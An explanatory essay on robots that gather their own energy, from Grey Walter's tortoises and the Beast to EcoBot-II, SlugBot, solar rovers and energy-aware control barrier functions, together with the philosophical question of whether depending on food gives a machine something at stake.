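# Robots that feed themselves, and whether depending on food gives a machine something at stake

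## What it means for a robot to feed itself

EcoBot-II is a small wheeled robot that ran on dead flies. Engineers at the University of the West of England in Bristol built it in the mid-2000s around eight microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and pass electrons to an electrode, producing a small current. With one fly in each cell, the robot worked for eleven days before it stopped. In that time, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues report in *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006), it moved about two metres towards a lamp and sent out temperature readings by radio.

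EcoBot-II is one of a loose group of machines that gather their own energy. Some drive back to a charger, some collect sunlight, and a few digest raw food on board. Engineers want them for places where nobody can easily change a battery. The Bristol group imagined one robot that would patrol a sewer and run on the blockages it cleared, and another that would feed on plankton while it reported on ocean conditions. Philosophers are interested in whether a robot that stops because it finds no food has anything to lose, since starving is bad for an animal.

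### Deciding for itself and powering itself

When roboticists call a machine autonomous, they usually mean that it can choose its actions without human direction, whatever the source of its power. This is computational autonomy. A robot has energetic autonomy if it can get all the energy it needs from its surroundings, without people supplying it. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues draw this distinction in *Artificial symbiosis* and remark that robotics had given much more attention to computation than to collecting and managing energy.

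A machine can direct its own movement without supplying its own energy, and vice versa. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its own way round the furniture but runs on household electricity. *SunLightBots* (2026) describes the reverse case, a set of soft robots containing a material that slowly builds up stress in the light. The stress loads an elastic part until it snaps, then the mechanism resets and the cycle repeats, so weak but steady sunshine produces repeated bursts of swimming, crawling or jumping. These robots need no charging, but they can't sense where they are or steer towards anything, and their designers leave navigation and useful tasks to later work.

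EcoBot-II had two light sensors wired to its motors that turned it towards a lamp, but people fed it flies and kept its electrodes moist. The robot could not catch food or get rid of its own waste. Ieropoulos and colleagues therefore claim only a "partial" form of energetic autonomy for it.

In the full form of feeding itself, Melhuish and colleagues ask that a robot keep itself in a viable state for long periods, without falling into "an irrecoverable debt in any vital resource". Its tasks must also need more energy in total than it had on board when it set out, which rules out a machine that starts with a battery large enough for the whole job. The group cites NASA's Mars rover Spirit as an example because it ran on solar panels, even though controllers on Earth told it what to do. The vital resource can also be water. EcoBot-II's fuel cells lost water as they ran, and the team had to top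 them up with rainwater every week, so a robot of this kind could have plenty of flies to eat and still fail by drying out.

### An engine that acts on its own behalf

The Bristol engineers liken their idea of an autonomous robot to an idea from theoretical biology. *Molecular autonomous agents* (Kauffman, 2003) begins with a bacterium swimming towards a richer supply of glucose. Everyone would say that the bacterium is going to get food, yet it is only a physical system, and Stuart Kauffman asks what a physical system must be like for that description to fit. He answers that it must be able to reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

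A work cycle is the process an engine repeats. Hot, compressed gas in a cylinder expands by itself and pushes a piston outwards, but pushing the piston back takes energy. The cycle links the two strokes so that the engine returns to its starting state with some useful work left over. Kauffman draws his engine with a handle because the cylinder has to touch a hot body during one part of the cycle and a cold body during another, and somebody has to move it between them at the right moments. In a real engine, gears and chains do this.

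A robot could harvest energy by driving between hot and cool ground. In summer sun, asphalt can pass 65 °C while the grass beside it stays near 25 °C. *Autonomous thermodynamic cycles via robotic mobility and sensing* (Kuperman, Ben-Abu and colleagues, 2026) describes gas-filled capsules that a robot could carry for this purpose. The capsules snap from one stable shape to another as they warm up or cool down, and the snap moves a magnet past a coil to generate current. The group demonstrated the capsules in the laboratory and used a model to find routes on which the energy gained covers the energy spent on the detour. They compare this problem to an animal's foraging.

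Melhuish and colleagues adopt Kauffman's definition "without the burden of self-reproduction", but dropping reproduction also drops the requirement that a system build its own machinery. That requirement matters more here than offspring do, since a mule cannot reproduce but still eats on its own behalf. In Kauffman's account, somebody has to make an engine's cylinder and piston before the engine can do any work. A cell makes its own machinery. It spends energy building the membrane and enzymes that channel its energy, and these let it build more, until it has made a rough copy of itself. EcoBot-II repeated its cycle of charging and moving many times, but people had made every part of it except the bacteria.

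Kauffman also thinks that a system acting on its own behalf brings "a locus of value in a world of fact". He admits that he reaches this conclusion by definition, and he regards definitions as useful or useless, not true or false. So even if a robot fully met the shortened definition, a separate argument would be needed to show that anything was of value to it.

### Staying within limits

The idea of viable states comes from the study of organisms. An essential variable is a quantity, such as stored energy, that must stay within limits for the system to keep going. Di Paolo (2006), in lectures at the University of Sussex, gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples, and calls behaviour adaptive if it helps to keep such variables within their limits. A viability limit is the value of an essential variable beyond which the system fails and cannot recover by itself.

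Blood sugar shows how these fit together. When someone misses a meal, their blood sugar begins to drop, the liver releases some of its stored glucose, and the level comes back up. If the fast goes on, the person gets hungry and walks to the kitchen. Keeping internal conditions steady while outside conditions change is called homeostasis, and here it works through both an internal adjustment (the liver) and behaviour (the walk). Both can fail. Someone who has taken too much insulin may pass out from low blood sugar, which leaves them unable to eat, and they may die without help.

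Melhuish and colleagues hope for robots that regulate themselves both through internal processes and through behavior. A robot whose fuel cells were overheating might pump fluid through them faster or move into the shade.

A robot can stop moving without reaching its viability limit. EcoBot-II fell idle whenever the charge in its capacitors dropped to a set threshold, but its fuel cells kept producing current, and it moved again once the capacitors had recharged. Its viability limit was the death of the bacteria in the fuel cells, because without them it could no longer recover in this way.

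Having such a limit also doesn't amount to having something at stake. *A Matter of Time* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can look stable from outside, but the norms that govern their persistence have different sources. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees because the householder set it to twenty, and it would hold fifteen if set to that instead. The cell's standard seems to come from the cell's own upkeep. An observer can find a preferred state in almost anything, so finding one in a robot is weak evidence that the robot has something at stake.

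### Four levels of dependence

Robots differ in how much they depend on people for their upkeep. The most dependent robots carry a fixed store of energy, such as a charged battery, and stop when it runs out. Robots that recharge return to a source of ready-to-use energy, such as a docking station or a patch of sunlight. Foraging robots have to find raw fuel, such as slugs or fallen apples, and turn it into power. A robot that rebuilt its own parts would use some of what it took in to replace worn components, much as an animal renews its tissues.

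Real robots do not fit neatly into these levels. EcoBot-II could digest raw fuel but could not collect it. A robot that recharges from sunlight may have energetic autonomy while one that recharges at a docking station has none, because a power company supplies the station's electricity and nobody supplies the sunlight.

Batteries, chargers and foraged fuel concern a robot's energy supply, while rebuilding concerns the machine itself. Engineers and philosophers tend to misunderstand each other about rebuilding. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo find that the field of artificial life has not agreed on what "autonomy" means, and they propose distinguishing two senses. Behavioural autonomy concerns how independently a system acts. Constitutive autonomy is the property of a system whose own activity makes it the distinct system it is. Froese and colleagues say that researchers who focus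 on behaviour tend to play down the difference between robots and organisms, while those who focus on constitution treat it as absolute.

### Why a power supply interests philosophers

Much of the interest in constitution comes from enactivism, a view begun by Francisco Varela and colleagues. It holds that minds arise from the activity by which living bodies maintain themselves in a world. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, trace the name to a 1991 book by Varela and two co-authors. They contrast enactivism with an older picture in which the brain receives signals, builds an internal model of the world and then issues commands. Enactivists reply that a creature perceives by acting, and that what it perceives depends on what it needs. They often base this on autopoiesis, the process by which a living cell produces itself. Because an organism has to keep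 itself in existence, its interactions with its surroundings can succeed or fail by a standard that no one else set for it.

A system has stakes when events can be good or bad for the system itself, not only for its designer or user. On the enactivist view, a chess program has no stakes, however well it plays. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, attribute this difference to needs. A programmer can make a robot move as if it were satisfying needs, but an organism must meet its needs to continue existing, and a living system with no needs left is no longer alive. Nearly everything a robot does serves someone else's purpose, but a robot that has to eat seems to have one need of its own. For Stapleton and Froese, having needs is not enough for a bodily self, which means a subject's being, and on some accounts feeling itself to be, one living body distinct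 from its surroundings. They accept that a single cell acts on its needs and that things matter to it, but they reserve subjectivity for creatures that can also sense and assess the internal state of their own bodies.

Researchers dispute how much of this a machine could ever have. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), drawing on the cognitive scientists Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop, denies that a robot's operations give it any "metabolic stake" in what happens to it. On this view, using biological components would not help unless the whole robot produced and maintained itself, which seems to count against EcoBot-II, even with its bacteria. Stapleton and Froese are more permissive about materials. They accept that an artificial system might qualify, but only if it produced and maintained itself, and they would then call it a kind of artificial organism. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026)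 describes a wider range of views. Strong enactivists tie autonomy to metabolic self-production, while softer versions accept synthetic forms of self-maintenance that do not copy biology. Functionalists, who care about what a system does rather than what it is made of, require only an architecture capable of control, prediction and continuing self-regulation.

A robot that must gather and process its own energy, and that fails for good if it cannot, raises two questions. The first is whether the failure is bad for the robot or only for the people who wanted it to work. The second is whether a robot for which failure was bad would therefore be a bodily self. It might have something at stake and still be no more of a self than a bacterium is. Endurance records cannot answer either question, because a simple machine with a good solar panel may outlast a far more elaborate one. It matters more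 what the energy keeps in existence and what is lost when the supply ends.

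## Robots that recharge themselves

In the late 1940s W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small robots meant to return to a charger when their batteries ran low. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. Each had three wheels, a light sensor, a shell that doubled as a touch sensor, and a circuit with only two vacuum tubes. Walter wanted to find out whether a few richly connected parts could produce complex, animal-like behaviour.

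### The lamp in the hutch

*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes a robot tortoise's three responses to light. In the dark, one motor continuously steered the front wheel around while another drove it at half speed, so the robot looped across the floor as its sensor swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering motor and ran the drive motor at full speed, so the tortoise headed for the light. A bright light restarted the steering motor at half speed, and the tortoise veered away.

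Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger inside a hutch. The lamp was bright enough to repel a tortoise with a fresh battery. As the battery ran down, the amplifier's gain fell, and the circuit began to respond to the lamp as it would to a moderate light. The tortoise could then drive up to the lamp and into the hutch. Holland notes that contacts on the hutch floor connected it to the charger. The charging system held the tortoise still until its battery was full. With the gain restored, the lamp repelled it again and it drove out. The battery influenced the steering only because it powered the amplifier, and no part of the tortoise measured its energy.

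The tortoises' recharging cycle probably never worked from start to finish. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, finds no record of it succeeding. A 1950 BBC newsreel told viewers that Elsie ran home when her batteries began to fail, but Holland thinks someone had disabled the steering to get a straight run for the camera. Long-exposure photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but not that a low battery sent her there. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left alone, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger.

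*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a technical account of the circuits, adds that nobody saw the low-battery effect in a restored tortoise or two later replicas, although finer adjustment of the relays might produce it. It also reprints a rival explanation from 1951 by K. H. Fletcher, who thought a weak battery could no longer run the steering motor, so the tortoise failed to turn away.

### Plugging into the wall

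Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland had more success in the early 1960s with a robot they called the Beast. It looked like a large hatbox with a head on a boom, and it plugged itself into ordinary wall sockets. It had no computer. Transistor circuits controlled it, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Beast*.

The Beast found sockets by rolling its head along the corridor wall. If its battery was low when the head met a rectangle the size of a socket's cover plate, the head felt around until two prongs slid into the socket. Moravec's *Robot* (1998) describes a photocell circuit, added later, that let the larger of the laboratory's two machines spot sockets from a distance.

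Elizabeth Hall (1964) reported in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself* that by March 1964 the Beast had run for a total of over 400 hours, spread over almost a year. It had spent more than three-quarters of that time plugged in, which leaves at most about a hundred hours of roaming. When a reporter from *Mechanix Illustrated* came to watch a survival test one Monday morning, the Beast was in the workshop. The engineers had unplugged it on Friday and carted it away to finish charging, planning to resume the test from the same socket on Monday. After they put it back, it toured the corridor, returned to the socket and plugged itself in. It then left early and blundered about, apparently because of a fault. Charging tended to heat the circuits and disrupt them until they cooled.

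Even with these interruptions, the Beast found power when its battery ran low and set off again without anyone guiding it, which Walter's tortoises may never have done. However, the sockets were already in the walls, and the laboratory paid for the electricity.

### Competing with lamps

Around 1990 Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher in Brussels, and David McFarland, an Oxford specialist in animal behaviour, set out to rebuild Walter's experiment with Lego robots. As Steels recounts in *Intelligence with Representation*, each robot had a rod on top that touched the contacts of a charging station with a light above it. The robot steered for the light, usually hit the side of the station, backed off because of its obstacle avoidance and steered for the light again. It generally got in after one or two tries.

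The robots had no reason to leave a working charger, so Steels and McFarland added boxes containing lamps that ran off the same supply as the charging station. While the lamps burned, less energy reached the station. When a robot bumped into a box, the lamp inside dimmed for a while and more energy flowed to the charger. Constructor University's *Robot Ecosystem* calls this a working task "paid in energy". The lamp's signal attracted the robot and the collision pushed it back, and this repeated until the lamp was too dim to attract it, without anyone having programmed the number of bumps.

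The lamps recovered, so the work never ended. In the version described in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (Steels, 1995), the team also made it impossible for one robot to survive alone. A variable called charging motivation rose as each robot's battery emptied and strengthened its response to the charging station's light, which helped determine when it stopped working and went to recharge.

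When two robots shared the arena, each adjusted how much it worked. A robot worked slightly less in the next cycle if it had filled its battery and the station still had energy left, and more if the station had run short. Sometimes the pair settled into equal shares, but in other runs one robot ended up doing twice as much work as the other. This could start with a small chance difference. When one robot did slightly less, the other found the station short of energy and worked harder. That left more energy for the first robot, which then worked even less. The imbalance was limited because both would have stopped if the harder-working robot had run out of energy.

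Steels says the lamps gave the robots' behaviour meaning within their ecosystem. In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), he ties intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. Dimming a lamp does so in the sense that it helps keep a battery charged. But the experimenters had created the shortage and could have ended it by unplugging the lamps. The robots' work also maintained only their charge, while their motors, wheels and Lego frames wore out with use.

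### Queues and dead robots

Serge Kernbach faced a similar problem with more robots and no artificial competitors. His Jasmine microrobots ran for about an hour and a quarter on a full battery and took about 90 minutes to recharge fully at a wall with copper strips. Kernbach (2011), in *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms*, gives the voltages that governed their behaviour:

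| Battery voltage | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 4.2 V | Stops charging, because the battery is full |
| 4.0 V | May leave the dock early to free the slot for another robot |
| 3.65 V | Ideally starts looking for a dock |
| Below 3.2 V | Drops its current task and looks for a dock, with three to five minutes left |
| Below 3.05 V | Stops and needs a person to recharge it |

The last row gives the robot's viability limit. The robot can run again after somebody recharges it, so it is unclear whether it lost anything by stopping.

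Kernbach measured a swarm's efficiency as the share of time it spent on useful work. A partial charge takes about as long as the running time it provides, so the best possible efficiency is 0.5. A single robot reached 0.45 to 0.48. In swarms of up to 50 robots, efficiency fell to between 0.18 and 0.33, depending on the strategy, because robots queued for slots and crowded around the dock. In one experiment, several robots ran out of energy near the dock and formed a barrier across the arena. The robots behind it could not reach the dock, so they would run out too. Kernbach proposed that stranded robots might link up into a larger body that could step over such a barrier, and his group built 13 prototypes with connectors for this purpose.

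Swapping batteries removes most of the waiting. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, Walker S2, that takes out its own spent battery and fits a charged one from a rack. The robot can go back to work within minutes, but the spent battery still has to recharge, so a fleet needs more batteries than robots. With Jasmine's 75 minutes of running and 90 minutes of charging, continuous work would take 2.2 batteries per robot. Other engineers have tried sending mobile chargers to the working robots or leaving charged batteries along the route.

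### Keeping enough energy to get back

A fixed threshold like Kernbach's 3.2 volts works in a small arena where the dock is never more than a few minutes away. A robot three kilometres from its charger has to turn back much sooner than a robot parked beside it. The roboticist Magnus Egerstedt and colleagues have built this into a rule for robots that must work for longer than one battery charge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the mathematics behind it, gives the condition as

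h = E − E_min − ρ ≥ 0

where E is the energy in the battery, E_min is a reserve and ρ is the energy needed to reach a charger from the robot's present position. If the robot drives straight home at a steady speed v and draws power P, a trip of d metres takes d/v seconds and uses (P/v)d joules. The condition becomes

h = E − E_min − (P/v)d ≥ 0

The quantity h is the robot's margin, the energy it could spend on other things and still get home with its reserve untouched.

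Suppose a robot has a 360 kJ battery (100 watt-hours), keeps 36 kJ in reserve, and draws 50 W at 1 m/s, so it uses 50 J per metre. It can use 324 kJ for travel, enough for 6,480 m, so the farthest it can go and still return is 3,240 m. At that point it has used 162 kJ and has 198 kJ left. Subtracting the reserve and the 162 kJ needed for the trip home gives h = 0.

If the robot stops at 2,000 m instead, it has 260 kJ left and needs 100 kJ to get home, which leaves a margin of 124 kJ beyond its reserve. It could work there for about 41 minutes at 50 W before it had to leave. The reserve covers errors in these estimates. If soft ground made the return from 3,240 m take 20 percent more energy than planned, the robot would use nine-tenths of its reserve and reach the charger with 3.6 kJ.

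A rule that acted only when h reached zero would leave no room to slow down or turn. The controller therefore also limits how fast the margin can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses, and h is a control barrier function if the robot always has some command available that satisfies the inequality. The robot may use up a large margin quickly, but the permitted rate of loss shrinks in proportion to the margin and reaches zero at h = 0. Therefore h can never drop below its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

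In the example, suppose α is 0.01 per second and the robot draws 50 W at any speed. When it drives straight away from the charger at 1 m/s, the margin h shrinks by 100 J every second, because the battery loses 50 J and the trip home needs 50 J more. The rule allows this until h falls to 10 kJ, which happens 3,140 m from the charger. After that the robot has to slow down. At 5 kJ it must not go any farther out, and at zero it would have to drive home at full speed to keep the margin from falling. A robot that drove outward as fast as the rule allowed would turn round at about 3,170 m, roughly 70 m short of the theoretical limit.

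In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) start with whatever command the task calls for, such as driving to the next point on a survey. At each moment, the controller picks the closest command that satisfies the energy constraint. When the battery has plenty of charge, this is the original command. As the charge runs low, the constraint steers the robot towards the charger. To be cautious, Notomista and Egerstedt assume that the battery always drains at its fastest rate.

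Their controller does not plan ahead, so a robot could leave the charger with barely more than its minimum energy and have to come straight back. To prevent this, they added a second condition that pushes the stored energy towards full once charging has begun.

*Control Barrier Functions* reports a test on the Robotarium, a laboratory testbed for groups of small robots. Six wheeled robots watched over a rectangular area for longer than one battery charge would have lasted, avoided two other robots that served as moving obstacles, and took turns recharging. But their batteries were simulated, and the charging stations were images projected onto the floor. The test shows that the controller can manage energy, collisions and a task together, but it provides little evidence of how long robots would last with real batteries and plugs.

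Obstacles may block a robot's straight path back to its charger. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, therefore measure the distance along a path that the robot's planner keeps updating as it explores. They tested the method in simulation and on a rover, an AgileX Scout Mini. Their model gives the robot's power use at speed v as m₀ + m₁v + m₂v², where m₀ is the power it draws while standing still. Dividing by v gives the energy per metre, m₀/v + m₁ + m₂v. Driving very slowly wastes energy because the trip takes longer and the electronics draw power throughout. The speed that uses the least energy per metre is the square root of m₀/m₂.

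Fouad and colleagues' guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move and that the robot starts a fast charge or a battery swap once it gets close enough to the station. If a door closes behind the robot or the station has lost power, the robot can end up stranded even if the calculation is right at every step.

### Charging from the sun

A solar robot needs no charging station, but the places where it can charge change through the day. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore model light intensity as varying with place and time. The battery gains energy above a certain intensity and loses it below, so a robot that is running low has to find a bright enough patch. They checked their battery model against a 24-hour record from a solar-powered robot.

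Egerstedt's group built SlothBot, a robot that crawls along a wire strung between trees, to monitor the environment for long periods. Hanging from a wire takes far less energy than flying, and a robot that moves slowly can run on the small amount of power its solar panels supply. Its successor also has to cope with shade. Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt (2025), in *RaccoonBot*, describe how it moves along its wire in search of the best light, measuring its panel's output at each stop. It begins with steps of nearly eight metres, then shortens them and settles at the best place it has found. When the output there drops by 20 percent, it searches again with smaller steps.

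RaccoonBot also copes with an empty battery in a way the Jasmine robots could not. Its motor drives the wheels through a worm gear, which the wheels cannot turn backwards, so the robot can stay in place on the wire without power instead of falling.

The published tests of RaccoonBot were short. It made at least ten trips along a wire, climbed a 40-degree slope at a metre a minute and searched for sunlight five times at 25-minute intervals. Mendez-Flores and colleagues say that it achieved energy autonomy. The searches show that it can find a brighter spot, but they spanned less than two hours, too short to show that it can gather as much energy as it uses through nights and cloudy weeks.

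The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which both landed in 2004, have a far longer record. The Engineer reported in *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* that Opportunity had driven 30 km by about 2011, more than 50 times the distance its designers had planned for. The article compares this with the crew of Apollo 17, who covered more than 34 km on the Moon in three days. The rover was much slower, but nobody had to bring it fuel.

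Both missions ended when the rovers could no longer get enough sunlight. Spirit got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and could not tilt its panels towards the low winter sun, and controllers last heard from it in March 2010. A planet-wide dust storm darkened the sky over Opportunity in June 2018. The rover never made contact again, and NASA declared the mission over the following February. No controller could have saved Opportunity by choosing better movements, because there was nowhere brighter within reach. An energy constraint works only if some available action can keep the margin from falling.

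Solar power is also no use in sewers or deep water, which is why Ieropoulos and colleagues turned to food instead.

### What people still supply

A docking robot relies on people for nearly everything except the trip to the dock. Someone installs the charger, and a power company supplies its electricity. If the robot in the example reached a charger that didn't work with only its 36 kJ reserve left, it could run for another 12 minutes. It could reach another charger in that time only if someone had installed one within 720 m.

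Solar robots don't need the grid, but people still have to string the wire that RaccoonBot travels along, and would have to replace a broken panel. No one was on Mars to do such work, or to free the rover Spirit when it got stuck in the sand.

The energy constraint also doesn't account for battery wear. Notomista and Egerstedt set a minimum charge partly because running the battery too low shortens its life, but careful charging only slows the decline. When the example robot's battery has aged to 80 percent of its original capacity, it holds 288 kJ, and the robot can go out no farther than 2,520 m. The controller can keep the robot within that smaller range if it is updated with the new capacity, but it can't restore what the battery has lost, so someone eventually has to replace the battery.

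## Robots designed to hunt or gather fuel

In the late 1990s, before building EcoBot-II, engineers at the University of the West of England set out to make a robot that would live on slugs. Farmers Weekly's *Slug-digesting robot in development* (1997) described machines that would pick up or vacuum up slugs in crop fields and put them in a digester to ferment. The methane would recharge the robots' batteries.

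The team wanted its robot to get energy as most animals do, by catching something that moves. Kelly (1999), in *Towards real autonomy*, writes that the prey had to be plentiful, fairly large, slow, and a pest that people already killed. Slugs fitted well. British farmers were spending more than $32 million a year to poison them, and a field of winter wheat could hold up to 200 per square metre. Slugs also have no hard shell or skeleton to break down.

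### Telling a slug from a stone

Slugs come to the surface mainly at night, so SlugBot was designed to hunt in the dark and rest by day. Because driving over soft ground takes a lot of energy, the engineers gave the robot a 1.5-metre arm on a turntable, which could search about seven square metres before the robot had to move.

Under red light, grass and other plants look dark to an image sensor, while slugs look bright and their slime trails are invisible. The software kept every pixel above a set brightness and discarded the rest, but stones also look bright in red light.

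The software ruled out stones by their shape. It took the largest connected bright patch, drew a square around it with sides as long as the patch, and compared the numbers of bright and dark pixels in the square. A slug 32 mm long and 6 mm wide fills less than a fifth of its square, whereas a round stone fills nearly four-fifths. The result is the same whichever way the slug is pointing. The test would probably fail on a slug that had pulled itself into a ball, but the team thought that slugs are stretched out most of the time.

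### What SlugBot could do

SlugBot was meant to carry its catch to a stationary fermenter, where microbes would turn the slugs into biogas. A fuel cell would use the methane in the gas to charge batteries, and robots running low would recharge from them. Melhuish and colleagues compare this to leafcutter ants, which carry leaves home to feed a fungus and then eat the fungus. With a stationary fermenter, the robots don't have to carry its weight, but they must stay close enough to return to it. One proposal for extending their range was to let robots pass energy to each other, as some social insects share food.

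The prototype did much less. The University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy* gives the project's final status as of May 2001, when the robot could move, scan, detect and "almost collect" slugs while ignoring stones. The tests used a plastic slug in a laboratory made to resemble a field. The robot could not navigate back to a fermenter. The engineers expected to use satellite positioning and an infrared beacon for that, but this was still only an idea. Kelly's project page, the University of the West of England's *SlugBot*, adds that the gripper could not reach "slugs/sausages" lying in deep dips in the ground.

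Other accounts describe the gripper more favorably. *SlugBot* (Kelly and Melhuish, 2001) reports trials of the robot "hunting and catching slugs" in field-like conditions, and The Engineer later wrote that the arm found and captured them without trouble. It is unclear how often the robot caught a slug cleanly, and none of these accounts describes it being powered by slugs.

Popular descriptions overstated what SlugBot could do. *Time* reported that bacteria inside the robot ate the slugs and released electrons, but SlugBot carried no such bacteria. The team's own publicity may have encouraged this. *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (Kelly, Holland and colleagues, 1999) said only that the robots *will* live free, but *SlugBot* (Kelly, Holland and Melhuish, 2000), a conference abstract, introduces "a robot which lives free on agricultural land". SlugBot never lived on slugs, in a field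 or anywhere else, so it isn't an example of a machine that would have starved without prey.

### Could a slug hunter break even?

A foraging robot keeps going only if its food supplies at least as much usable energy as it spends. Over one day and night, that means

n × E × η ≥ S + C + I

where n is the number of slugs caught, E is the chemical energy in one slug and η is the fraction of that energy that ends up as electricity. On the other side, S is the energy spent searching and catching, C is the cost of carrying slugs to the fermenter and I is the cost of idling through the day.

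*The Body Size-Dependent Diet Composition of North American Sea Ducks in Winter* reports that gastropods, the group that includes slugs and snails, contain an average of 1.83 kJ per gram of wet weight, with a wide spread. Some field slugs weigh about a gram, and *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Predation by Carabid Beetles* describes one species passing that weight in late May. A rough value for E is therefore 1,830 J, which is generous for the smaller species that SlugBot was meant to catch.

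A hypothetical robot that draws 20 W while hunting for eight hours a day and 0.5 W while resting for the other sixteen would use 576 kJ for hunting and 29 kJ for resting. Four return trips to a fermenter 100 metres away, at 50 J per metre, would take another 40 kJ. The daily total would be 645 kJ, nearly nine-tenths of it for hunting.

How many slugs that requires depends on η. Melhuish and colleagues measured it for dead flies in microbial fuel cells, the technology the Bristol team took up after SlugBot. On the bench, cells that took oxygen from the air turned an average of 15.9 percent of the flies' energy into electricity. In EcoBot-II's long run, the figure was 1.35 percent. Assuming slugs convert about as well as flies:

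| Energy converted to electricity | Electricity per slug | Slugs needed per night | Time available per slug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (unattainable) | 1,830 J | 350 | 82 seconds |
| 15.9% (flies, on the bench) | 291 J | 2,200 | 13 seconds |
| 1.35% (flies, on the robot) | 25 J | 26,000 | 1.1 seconds |

An arm might catch one slug every 82 seconds. Catching one every 13 seconds all night would be very hard, because the robot also has to inspect the ground, reject stones and drive to the next patch. Catching one every second would be impossible. There would be enough slugs, at least in a badly infested field, where a density of 200 per square metre would put about 1,400 within the arm's reach.

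The design fails at converting slugs into electricity, and the slowness of the conversion makes the problem worse. To spend 645 kJ a day, the robot needs an average of about 7.5 W. A single fuel cell in the Bristol experiments averaged around 20 microwatts, so the robot would need some 370,000 of them, weighing 29 tonnes. The original methane system would give different figures, but The Engineer also concluded that its combustor and methane fuel cell were never going to produce enough energy for SlugBot to work by itself.

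A robot that used less power would have a better chance. If hunting took only 2 W, the robot would need one slug every 66 seconds, by the same calculation at 15.9 percent. But 2 W is very little power for a machine that Time compared in size to a lawn mower. The estimate also leaves out any energy needed to keep the fermenter warm on a cold night. And if the robot succeeded as pest control, it would reduce its own food supply.

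### The sugar-fed train

Stuart Wilkinson at the University of South Florida worked on digesting food while the Bristol team worked on catching it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land*, he got the idea in 1996 from a graduate student whose home-brewed beer had exploded. He thought the gas from yeast, which could burst a bottle, might also turn a robot's wheels, and he called this the "flatulence engine". But a useful robot also needs electricity for its computer, radio and sensors, and converting the motion into current would have wasted much of the energy. He switched to microbial fuel cells after finding the work of the British electrochemist H. Peter Bennetto.

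Wilkinson used the word "gastrobot" for a robot with a stomach. The one he built, known as Gastronome or Chew Chew, was a three-car train about a metre long. In its fuel cell, *E. coli* bacteria broke down sugar, and a chemical carried some of their electrons to an electrode. This charged a battery that ran the motor. The robot's oesophagus let carbon dioxide out and kept air from entering with the food, because even a little oxygen would have stopped the flow of electrons.

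Discover reported that Gastronome took 18 hours to digest a meal of three sugar cubes, which gave it 15 minutes of power, so it was moving less than 2 percent of the time. Three cubes weigh perhaps 10 grams and contain about 170 kJ, which would supply 190 W for those 15 minutes if the fuel cell captured all of it. A small train on a level track needs far less, so most of the energy must have gone elsewhere.

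Wilkinson (2001), in *Hungry for success*, argues that robots with stomachs could work outdoors for longer than any alternative, and compares the energy density of foods with that of batteries and petrol. The comparison favours food only if the robot can extract the energy. The robot must also find the food, which Gastronome could not do, since it ran on a fixed track and people fed it refined sugar. MIT Technology Review (2001) noted that a robot eating real vegetation would eventually become constipated, because Wilkinson had not worked out how to get rid of the waste. Gastronome's sugar diet avoided this problem. Any solution would also have to keep the electron-carrying chemical from leaving with the waste, and Smithsonian Magazine compared this to needing a kidney.

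SlugBot could only find food, and Gastronome could only use it. Combining these abilities would not have produced a working forager, because neither robot came close to converting food into energy fast enough to power a search.

### A robot that would burn brush

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, was an American military project for a robot that would burn its fuel instead of digesting it. According to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010), bacteria were an unattractive alternative because EcoBot-III, the bacteria-powered successor to EcoBot-II, captured only about 1 percent of the energy in its food.

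*EATR* (Finkelstein, 2010), a set of slides by the head of Robotic Technology Inc., describes a plan for a vehicle that would recognise vegetation, cut it with a tool such as a circular saw on a robotic arm, and feed it through a shredder into a furnace. The furnace would make steam to drive an engine, which would charge a battery. Finkelstein imagined the vehicle scouting for long periods without refuelling, or foraging for itself while the soldiers it accompanied rested.

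One part of this existed by July 2009. Biodiesel Magazine reported that Cyclone Power Technologies, which was developing the engine, had connected a compact biomass furnace to its steam generator and made enough steam to run a six-cylinder engine. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the $850,000 project.

Almost a year later, Finkelstein's slides still presented foraging as something yet to be demonstrated. The first demonstration was to show a system that could tell wood, grass and leaves from rocks, metal and glass, pick up the right material and turn it into enough electricity for its own sensors, computers and arm. The demonstration did not require a vehicle, and the engine would not power any wheels until a later phase, so even complete success would have shown only a stationary machine feeding itself from material within reach.

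According to the slides, a rough analysis found the planned missions "energetically feasible". Burning wood does improve the energy budget, since air-dried wood holds around 15 kJ per gram, eight times as much as a slug. Wood also stays within reach during the day, when slugs are underground. But a vehicle uses far more energy than a slug hunter. A steam engine that turned a tenth of the fuel's heat into work would burn nearly 29 kg of dry wood an hour at 16 horsepower. The robot would have to find, cut and shred all of that, and green plants, which are mostly water, would yield much less energy. Gathering the fuel therefore becomes a major difficulty, as well as converting it.

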